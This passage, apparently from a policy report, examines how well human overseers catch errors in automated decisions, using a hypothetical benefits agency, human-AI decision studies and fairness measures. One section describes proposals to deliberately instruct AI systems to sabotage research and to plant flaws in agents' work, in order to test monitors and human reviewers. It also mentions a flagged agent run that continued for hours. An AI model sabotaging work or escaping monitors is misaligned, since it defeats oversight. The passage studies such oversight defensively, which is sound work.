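Seeded errors can also make overseers better at finding real ones, because they make errors more common. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. They found more of them when the real displays were mixed with extra ones that contained known targets and were followed by feedback. An earlier set of experiments had tried seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts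 of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. The extra displays in Becker and colleagues' study, which were scattered among the real ones, did not increase false alarms.

The improvement was narrow, however. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a further experiment, four-fifths of the planted targets matched one letter, and eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter.

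If the agency seeded only overpayments, its overseers might learn to spot overpayments and pass the test while missing as many wrongful refusals as before. The seeded errors should match the mix of errors that the system makes. The agency can estimate that mix from blind second reviews, so the two methods work best together.

Seeding work with planted cases may not be the best way to catch more errors, even if it is a good way to count them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve target detection compared with having two people screen each case.

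### Seeds that are too easy or too obvious

Natural errors are hard to copy. If the agency builds its seeds from past mistakes, it can use only those that somebody found, which are probably easier to spot than the rest. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in retrospect. The agency could do the same with errors that an overseer missed and that were later found on appeal.

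If the agency creates a wrong refusal for a test by changing one figure in a sound claim, that figure may clash with the rest of the file. An overseer could then catch the seeded error by noticing the mismatch, without understanding the rule that the system broke.

Overseers may also work more carefully if they suspect a test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection for this reason. The agency could seed test claims all year, so that overseers know a test is always possible but not which claims are tests. Any extra care would then be part of their normal work, but it would disappear if the agency stopped seeding.

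### Airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors as a working standard for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports it, and a screener who does so learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

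Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. They then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images. About 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Only 8 per cent of the images projected onto bags had these faults, and most of the faulty images were projected onto loose items in trays.

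Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images look realistic. The figures partly support this, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. But a screener near the minimum could pass by learning to spot the flaws in the unrealistic images, so the problem matters most for the people the test is meant to identify.

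This test is practical in baggage screening because a bag either contains a gun or does not, a projected image of a gun harms nobody, and screeners work quickly. At the three to five seconds per bag that Fleck and Mitroff cite, a screener could inspect 9,200 images in about ten hours. An overseer would need 920 hours to review the same number of claims.

Airports can also base the score on hits alone because a false alarm usually only delays a traveller while someone searches the bag. At the benefits agency, a false alarm turns a correct decision into a wrong one.

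### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane and distance without the driver steering. The driver must still be ready to take over, and the regulation sets measurable criteria for this. If the car hasn't detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, it must treat the driver as unavailable. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by slowing to a stop, but it normally waits at least 10 seconds after the request.

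These requirements are easy to test because they apply to the car. An engineer can sit in the driver's seat, ignore the warning and time what happens. The regulation measures whether drivers are available, using signs such as blinking and head movement. It sets no score for how well they steer after they take over, so a driver who counts as available can still react badly.

Availability is also easier to detect in a car. Cameras and sensors can check it every few seconds, and the car's software can flag when it needs help. An overseer looking at a claim may not be reading it, and the agency's software often can't identify the claims it got wrong. Still, the agency could copy the car's fallback by having the system hold a decision if nobody opened the file in time, although a late payment can also hurt a claimant.

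Hiring is less like either example. An employer often can't establish what the right decision was, even with unlimited time, because reasonable people disagree about who the best candidate is.

### Proposals to report seeded flaws and review records

Two papers from 2026 propose similar measures for companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies do much of their research with AI agents, software that carries out long tasks by itself, and their staff can check only a small part of the work.

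Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies keep records on randomly selected outputs, such as changes to code. Each record would show whether and how a person reviewed the output, whether AI helped, which defects were found, when they were found, and how serious they were. The companies would report the share of outputs with defects at each level of review. Chan and colleagues also propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled environment and reporting how often the company's oversight detects the sabotage.

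Review records are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues note that a "review" may be a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, and that later checks won't find every defect. Companies may also review their riskiest work most closely, so carefully reviewed outputs could have more defects than outputs nobody read, even if the reviews were excellent. Assigning the level of review at random, at least for low-risk outputs, would allow a fairer comparison.

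Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that neither automated monitors nor people catch. Companies would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions that they reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and report how many of these proposals people override. The researchers cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories as precedents. The laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

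They would also measure how long it takes to flag a problem, review it and fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could cause much longer delays. Anthropic's staff carry out roughly 50 reviews a week, and at that rate 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear.

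The combined figure for seeded flaws can look good even when the human reviewers catch none. If the monitors caught 95 flaws out of 100 and the people caught none, only 5 per cent would get through. A standard should therefore require a separate hit rate for the human reviewers, including on flaws that the monitors miss. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures, but Pistillo and colleagues report that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

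## How well do people catch the errors of automated systems?

People often catch fewer than half of the errors that automated systems make, and they also challenge some correct outputs. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, where researchers know the right answers but little is at stake. The rest comes from agencies and courts, where the decisions are real but the right answers are often uncertain.

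### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The largest body of evidence measures overall performance, not errors caught. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as an overseer does.

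People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

One of the pooled studies shows how much the benefit of adding a person to an AI depends on the person's own ability. Its AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so adding a person to the AI would have raised the number of errors per 1,000 reviews from 270 to 310. On the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so adding a person would have cut the errors per 1,000 pictures from 270 to 100.

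The same pattern held across the experiments. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The benefits agency's caseworkers would make 800 errors without the software, compared with the software's 500, so combining the two may produce more errors than using the software alone.

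Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Almost none of the 420 papers they included had been in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison (*g*, with 95% confidence interval) | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
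| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The newer AI has not closed the gap, though the intervals overlap, so the gap hasn't clearly widened either. Only 54 of the newer experiments measured the AI alone, and the update leaves out the rule-based software that many agencies use. Still, on average, people and systems working together in these experiments would not have met a standard that required them to outperform the better of the two alone.

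### Planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how many of an AI's errors people notice. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, giving each video marks from 1 to 5 for ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's marks and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each mark, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's marks with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and counted only the 26 replacements that an expert could check from the video itself.

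The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the AI's correct marks. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. Their instructions were to verify the AI's marks and not copy them, so all of them knew that it could be wrong.

At these rates, overseers at the benefits agency who changed every decision they disagreed with would correct 220 of the 500 errors but overturn 950 right decisions, raising the total number of errors from 500 to 1,230. By the break-even condition, they would reduce errors only if the system got more than about 18.5 per cent of its decisions wrong.

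More caution would prevent the damage but achieve almost nothing else. The experts' sensitivity (*d'*) is about 1.1, slightly below overseer B's 1.3. If the usual bell curves apply, overseers with the experts' sensitivity and the best possible criterion would correct about ten of the 500 errors and spoil about seven right decisions. To be useful at a 5 per cent error rate, they would have to get better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

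The agency can't assume that its own overseers would do as badly. The experts faced no consequences for disagreeing with a mark, whereas an overseer may think harder before reversing a decision. The researchers also altered 34 of the 120 marks, so errors were far more common than at the agency, and people tend to miss more errors when they are rare. The right marks were also partly a matter of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another when they marked the work before seeing the AI's marks, and one researcher settled the official answers.

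After seeing a planted error, the experts changed their own mark only 21 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their ratings. This does not show that the experts let errors through, because they had already marked the videos themselves. An expert who had rightly given a video 4, and then saw the AI give it 1, had no reason to change anything.

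People have particular trouble catching errors when an AI takes many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could read a description of every step and intervene at any point.

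### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

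A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers overrode the tool, by not investigating, in 43 per cent of the cases it wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all the cases it labelled mandatory.

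The workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers chose well.

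De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why the workers caught errors in the scores. The workers could still open the county's records and listen to the caller, so they could see a family's history even when the fault left it out of the score. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and a worker who joined later might rely on the tool more.

In the study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault. But the correct score is only a prediction, and a worker may have good reasons to ignore it, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The 43 per cent is therefore a rough hit rate, and nobody can say how many of the other overrides were mistakes.

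### Bail decisions

Bail judges have more freedom to override recommendations, and most seem to use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who received a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detention recommendations, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

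A judge might override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To measure only how well judges assess risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. To get around the selective labels problem, they used the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges.

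Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges did no better than random when they overrode it. Overriding added an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, to the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an inspector could not have identified them by their override rates. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. Weaker judges were more likely to overreact to dramatic events, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

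*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but were not significantly more accurate. The judges seem to have decided better than the risk assessment would have alone, since following its recommendation every time would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. These results are interim, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

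The two findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the cut-off between release and cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. A standard-setter would need to know which comparison a hit rate reflects, because correcting a harsh cut-off takes a different skill from spotting a misjudged defendant.

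Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it is accurate. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if it went against the recommendation. Training people to spot errors would not remove that incentive.

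### Job centres in Poland

Overseers of the profiling software in Poland's job centres had less room to disagree with it. The software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which covered 2, 65 and 33 per cent of them, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society. Some of the input was crude; for example, a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers.

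Clerks could change a profile but rarely did, even though not all of them trusted the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. HIIG describes pressures from workload and management, as well as rules that made it difficult to change someone's category.

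Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A low hit rate in such a system would be weak evidence of the clerks' ability. The rate would also be hard to calculate, since no investigation can establish which of three profiles a person truly belongs in.

### Do the usual safeguards help?

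For a long time, the evidence gave little support to the common assumption among lawmakers and regulators that people oversee a system better when they understand it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations, and one in which people found it harder to detect the errors of a more transparent model. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference.

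The 2026 update is more favourable to explanations. People gained more from AI when it provided explanations (*p* = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone. They also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations may therefore help people do better than they would alone, but there is still little evidence that they help people outperform the system.

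The form of the explanation probably matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that shows what the task requires and what the agent has assumed, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the standard display (*g* = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the results suggest that an agency might get a misleading answer if it asked its overseers whether such a display helped.

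The EDPS recommends showing overseers confidence scores, which estimate how likely each output is to be correct. Showing these scores made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be low when the system is wrong.

A good confidence score could still help a lot by directing overseers to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose 400 of the agency's 500 wrong decisions were among the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If overseers reviewed only those 1,000, 40 per cent of the decisions they saw would be wrong. With the hit and false-alarm rates from the teaching-video experiment, they would correct 176 errors and change 60 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 384 errors in all, compared with 1,230 if they reviewed every claim.

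Training that consists of warnings has a weak record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The bail judges had been trained on how the risk scores worked and could see every factor behind them, yet most of their overrides made things worse. Practice on known errors, with feedback, looks more promising, but the experiments with planted targets suggest that people mainly get better at finding the kind of error they practised on.

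The hotline workers in Allegheny County had instead learned how to decide cases without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this helped, though their study could not separate its effect from that of the workers' access to the records. An agency could test this by first training some new caseworkers to make decisions unaided, then comparing their hit rates with those of other recruits.

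A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on what happens when the two disagree. The next table applies the rates from the teaching-video experiment to the agency's 10,000 claims, assuming the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 220 | 950 | 1,230 |
| Either reviewer can override | 343 | 1,805 | 1,962 |
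| Both must agree to override | 97 | 95 | 498 |

Letting either reviewer override the system catches the most errors but also leaves the most errors in the final decisions, because it nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both reviewers to agree removes most of the false alarms, but the agency would pay two people to review every claim and have only two fewer errors than with no review.

It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. One of the teaching videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A second reviewer from the same group would not have caught the error, though one with different expertise might have.

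People may rely less on a system's errors if they decide before seeing its output. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer first, reduced over-reliance on AI. In their own experiment, experts decided first, and only about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors moved towards the wrong mark. On the marks that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's views, so they still learned something from the AI after deciding first. However, no group saw the AI's marks first, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

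With this safeguard, the agency would have to decide all 10,000 claims by hand, which would remove most of the reason for having the software. It could instead apply the safeguard to a sample, or to the claims where errors do the most harm.

Dividing the work may do more than any of these. In the 2026 update, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, both when compared with people alone (*p* = 0.005) and when compared with the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division, too few to show a significant gain (*g* = 0.22). At the agency, the software might add up a claimant's income while a caseworker decides whether two people live as a couple. The caseworker would then be making part of the decision instead of checking all of it, which would no longer be oversight under some definitions.

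### Losing the skill to check

People may also get worse at finding errors after working with a system for some time. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in roughly the three months before and after its arrival. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

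The most likely explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the tool. But the researchers did not assign the tool at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed, or the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also measured how well doctors work alone, not how well they catch the tool's mistakes.

A similar loss of skill among overseers would seriously affect the agency, though. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell by about a fifth. If overseer A's hit rate also fell by a fifth, from 60 to 48 per cent, with the same number of false alarms, A would remove a net 50 errors instead of 110. The agency would miss this decline if it tested A only at the start.

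When caseworkers lose skill, the comparison with their unaided work also becomes easier to pass. If their errors when working alone rose from 800 to 1,000, the software would look better even though it had not improved.

### Could one threshold hold across sectors?

Hit rates vary so much between settings that a single required rate would be too easy to meet in some and unattainable in others. The table also includes the airport and mammogram studies, in which people searched images for planted targets instead of checking a system's decisions.

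| Setting | What people had to catch | Share caught | Share wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport baggage | Projected images of weapons | 88% | Not part of the score |
| Breast screening | Planted mammograms with cancer | 70% | Not comparable |
| Teaching videos | Planted wrong marks | 44% | 10% |
| Child-welfare calls | Wrong "mandatory" labels | 43% | Unknown |

The average baggage screener would meet a threshold of 80 per cent, but the other three groups would fall short. This would not mean those groups were careless, because a gun has a recognisable shape, while a teaching video that deserves 4 for pacing looks much like one that deserves 2.

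Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are, and how well the available interventions work. The hotline workers could check the tool's inputs against the county's records. The experts who missed the mistake about DNA had teaching experience but did not know enough biology. The Polish clerks worked under rules that made changes difficult. A standard that set only a hit rate would not distinguish between these three causes of failure, which call for better information, different staff and different rules respectively.

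The system's accuracy matters too, because the break-even condition gets harder to meet each time an upgrade makes the software more accurate.

A requirement that review do more good than harm could apply across sectors, with each agency measuring its own hit rate, false-alarm rate and system accuracy. The agency would also have to decide whose rates to measure. Judged by their average, all the bail judges would have failed, including the one in ten whose overrides improved on the algorithm. But the sample sizes needed to test individual overseers suggest that few agencies could identify those people with confidence.

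## How is fairness turned into a measure, and can overseers meet it?

An overseer can check whether a decision is wrong by comparing it with the benefit rules, but, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before the overseer can check whether the decision is unfair. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act refers to discrimination and unfair bias but specifies no measure of fairness. A supplier, an agency or a standards committee therefore has to supply one, which requires several value judgements.

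### From a value to a number

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply the social sciences' account of measurement to fairness. They treat fairness as a construct, like creditworthiness or teacher quality, that people can measure only through something observable. Any measure of it therefore needs testing for reliability and validity. They count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. They also argue that disputes about fairness measures are often disputes about what fairness is, which better data would not settle.

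Suppose that 2,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 claims come from people born abroad, and that the software's 500 errors are distributed like this:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualify and receive a grant | 4,560 | 900 |
| Qualify but receive a refusal | 240 | 100 |
| Don't qualify but receive a grant | 128 | 32 |
| Don't qualify and receive a refusal | 3,072 | 968 |

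To turn these counts into a measure of fairness, the agency has to decide which idea of fairness to apply, how to define it, which groups to compare, what data to use and where to set the threshold.

Fairness might mean that the system should work equally well for claimants wherever they were born. Some claimants may care more about whether an official listened to them, which this idea already leaves out and which no count of grants and refusals can measure.

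Whether the software looks fair can depend on the definition of fairness. It wrongly refuses 5 per cent of qualifying claimants born in the country and 10 per cent of those born abroad, so it looks unfair when judged by wrongful refusals. But it looks fair when judged by the share of its grants that are correct, which is about 97 per cent in both groups.

"Born abroad" is also a broad group. If 400 of its 1,000 qualifying claimants are refugees, and the software wrongly refuses 80 of them, the wrongful refusal rate is 20 per cent for refugees and about 3 per cent for everyone else born abroad, which is lower than the rate for people born in the country. An agency that compared only two groups would miss this difference, but dividing claimants into smaller groups makes the figures depend more on chance.

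The table assumes that the agency knows who qualifies, but in practice it might count only successful appeals as wrongful refusals. If half of the wrongly refused claimants born in the country appeal and win, but only a fifth of those born abroad do, the agency will record 120 wrongful refusals in the first group and 20 in the second. The apparent rates are then 2.5 and 2 per cent, so claimants born abroad seem to face the lower risk when they actually face the higher one. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) cites a real case of misleading data, in which a health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical need. African-American patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm perpetuated a bias against them.

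The last choice is how large a gap to accept. The agency might allow wrongful refusals to be 1.25 or 1.5 times as common in one group as in another, and its data cannot show which limit is right.

Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, recommend separating these judgements from the measurement. People responsible for a product and its policies decide whose errors matter most, and analysts then check whether the system delivers what they decided. At the agency, its leaders, or the minister they answer to, would choose the definition and threshold openly. Otherwise an analyst might choose them by picking a formula from a software package.

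### Four definitions of fairness

Let *D* be the decision (1 for a grant, 0 for a refusal) and *Y* be whether the claimant qualifies (1 if so, 0 if not). Let *G* be the claimant's group (*h* if born in the country, *a* if born abroad). P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) is then the share of claimants born abroad who receive a grant.

**Equal selection rates**, also called demographic parity, require the agency to grant the same share of claims in each group:

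P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *h*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*)

The agency grants 58.6 per cent of claims from people born in the country and 46.6 per cent from people born abroad, so it fails this definition of fairness. People who favour the definition often distrust the existing standard of who qualifies. A rule that demands ten years of local contributions, for example, may itself be unfair to immigrants, and applying it with equal accuracy to both groups would not help them. But Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, repeat a standard objection that a decision-maker can equalise the rates by selecting unqualified people when groups differ in how many people qualify. The agency would need to make 240 more grants to people born abroad to raise their rate to 58.6 per cent. Only 100 people in that group qualify but have not received a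 grant, so at least 140 of the new grants would be wrong.

**Equal error rates** require each kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups:

P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *h*) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*)

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *h*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*)

The first line concerns wrongful refusals (5 and 10 per cent) and the second wrongful grants (4 and 3.2 per cent). Researchers call the pair equalised odds. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, applies only to qualified people and so uses only the first line. The moral idea is that people with the same entitlement should face the same risk of a mistake.

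The agency could satisfy the first line by wrongly refusing another 240 people born in the country, which would help nobody. Bakalar and colleagues use an invented cancer clinic to make a subtler objection. Its doctor considers a missed cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so the best policy is to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Applied to everyone, this rule misses 22 per cent of the women's cancers and 43 per cent of the men's, because more of the men with cancer had looked low-risk. To equalise the two rates, the doctor would have to treat some men for whom treatment does more harm than good on average, or withhold treatment from some women it would help.

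That argument works best when both kinds of mistake harm the same person, as they do with a patient. A claimant suffers from a wrongful refusal, while taxpayers bear most of the cost of a wrongful grant. Bakalar and colleagues accept that in such cases somebody has to decide whose interests come first.

**Equal predictive value** starts from the decision and asks how often it is right:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *h*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *a*)

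The agency almost meets this standard, with grants that are right 97.3 and 96.6 per cent of the time for the two groups. A stricter version applies the same test to refusals, which are right 92.8 and 90.6 per cent of the time. The reasoning is that a decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it, so that nobody has reason to take a grant to an immigrant less seriously. The objection is that the agency comes close to passing even though qualifying claimants born abroad are twice as likely to be refused as other qualifying claimants.

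**Like treatment of like cases** compares individuals instead of groups. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) relate it to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, and give a common formula for it. For any two claimants *x* and *y*,

*d*(out) ≤ *L* × *d*(in)

Here *d*(in) is how much the two claims differ, *d*(out) is how differently the software treats them, and *L* is a constant that somebody must choose. If the software scores claims from 0 to 100, two claims differ by 2 units, and *L* is 3, their scores may differ by at most 6 points.

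The difficulty is choosing *d*(in), the distance measure for inputs. Someone who treats ten years of work abroad as similar to ten years at home will find the software unfair to immigrants, while someone who doesn't may find nothing wrong. Biewer and colleagues note that distance measures are at best approximations and that no single one suits every setting. The definition also permits large gaps between groups if their circumstances differ enough by the chosen measure.

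The three group definitions generally conflict when one group qualifies more often than the other, as in this case, so the agency cannot simply require all three.

### The four-fifths rule

One fairness measure does have a threshold. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employee selection. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer may then have to justify. New York City's hiring law uses similar ratios.

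Applied to the benefits agency, the calculation is

46.6 / 58.6 = 0.795

The agency narrowly fails. With six more grants to people born abroad it would pass, even if none of the six qualified.

The rule is unreliable in small samples. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio of the hiring rates is 35 per cent to 50 per cent, or 0.7, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. Even if every man and woman had the same 50 per cent chance of being hired, two groups of 20 would fail the rule about 46 per cent of the time by luck. The guidelines acknowledge the problem and allow for statistical significance.

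In large samples the rule can be too lenient. If the agency granted 50 per cent of the 8,000 claims and 41 per cent of the 2,000, the ratio of 0.82 would pass, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The result also depends on which outcome the agency counts. Grant rates of 98 and 90 per cent give a ratio of 0.92, which also passes, but the second group is refused five times as often as the first.

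### What an overseer cannot see in one file

An overseer reviewing a single refused claim can find out whether the claimant qualifies, but could not tell from that one file if the software wrongly refused people born abroad twice as often as other claimants.

Reading many files may not help an overseer, and could even mislead. In 100 typical claims from the agency, 48 come from qualifying people born in the country, and the software wrongly refuses 2.4 of them on average. Another ten come from qualifying people born abroad, and it wrongly refuses one of them on average. An overseer who caught every mistake would therefore see more than twice as many wrongful refusals in the first group, although qualifying people in the second group are twice as likely to be wrongly refused.

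Case-by-case review and monitoring of totals therefore need different standards. A standard for case reviewers could require them to apply the same rules and the same care to everyone. The agency could test this with pairs of seeded claims that differ only in the claimant's birthplace, sending each claim in a pair to a different overseer. Holding a case reviewer responsible for the overall gap would be unreasonable, because a reviewer who tried to close it alone, by approving doubtful claims from people born abroad, would be treating like cases differently.

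A standard for monitoring totals would have to assign the monitoring to someone who can see results by group and can have the software changed, and specify how much data they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5 and 10 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance, the agency would need about 430 qualifying claimants from each group. Only half of the claimants born abroad qualify, so it would have to investigate about 860 of their claims in full, whereas a random 10 per cent audit would cover only 200.

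### When overrides create a gap

Review can change the gap between groups as well as the number of errors. The next table shows the share of qualifying claimants who are still refused after review. For simplicity, it assumes that overseers never change a correct grant.

| Software and review | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, no review | 5% | 10% |
| Original software; overseers correct 60% of wrongful refusals in both groups | 2% | 4% |
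| Original software; overseers correct 20% for people born in the country, 60% for people born abroad | 4% | 4% |
| Fairer software (5% in both groups); overseers correct 60% for people born in the country, 20% for people born abroad | 2% | 4% |

In the last row, the software treats both groups equally and the overseers introduce the gap. Every override is correct, so an inspector who re-examined only the overrides would miss the fault, which is in the refusals the overseers left unchanged.

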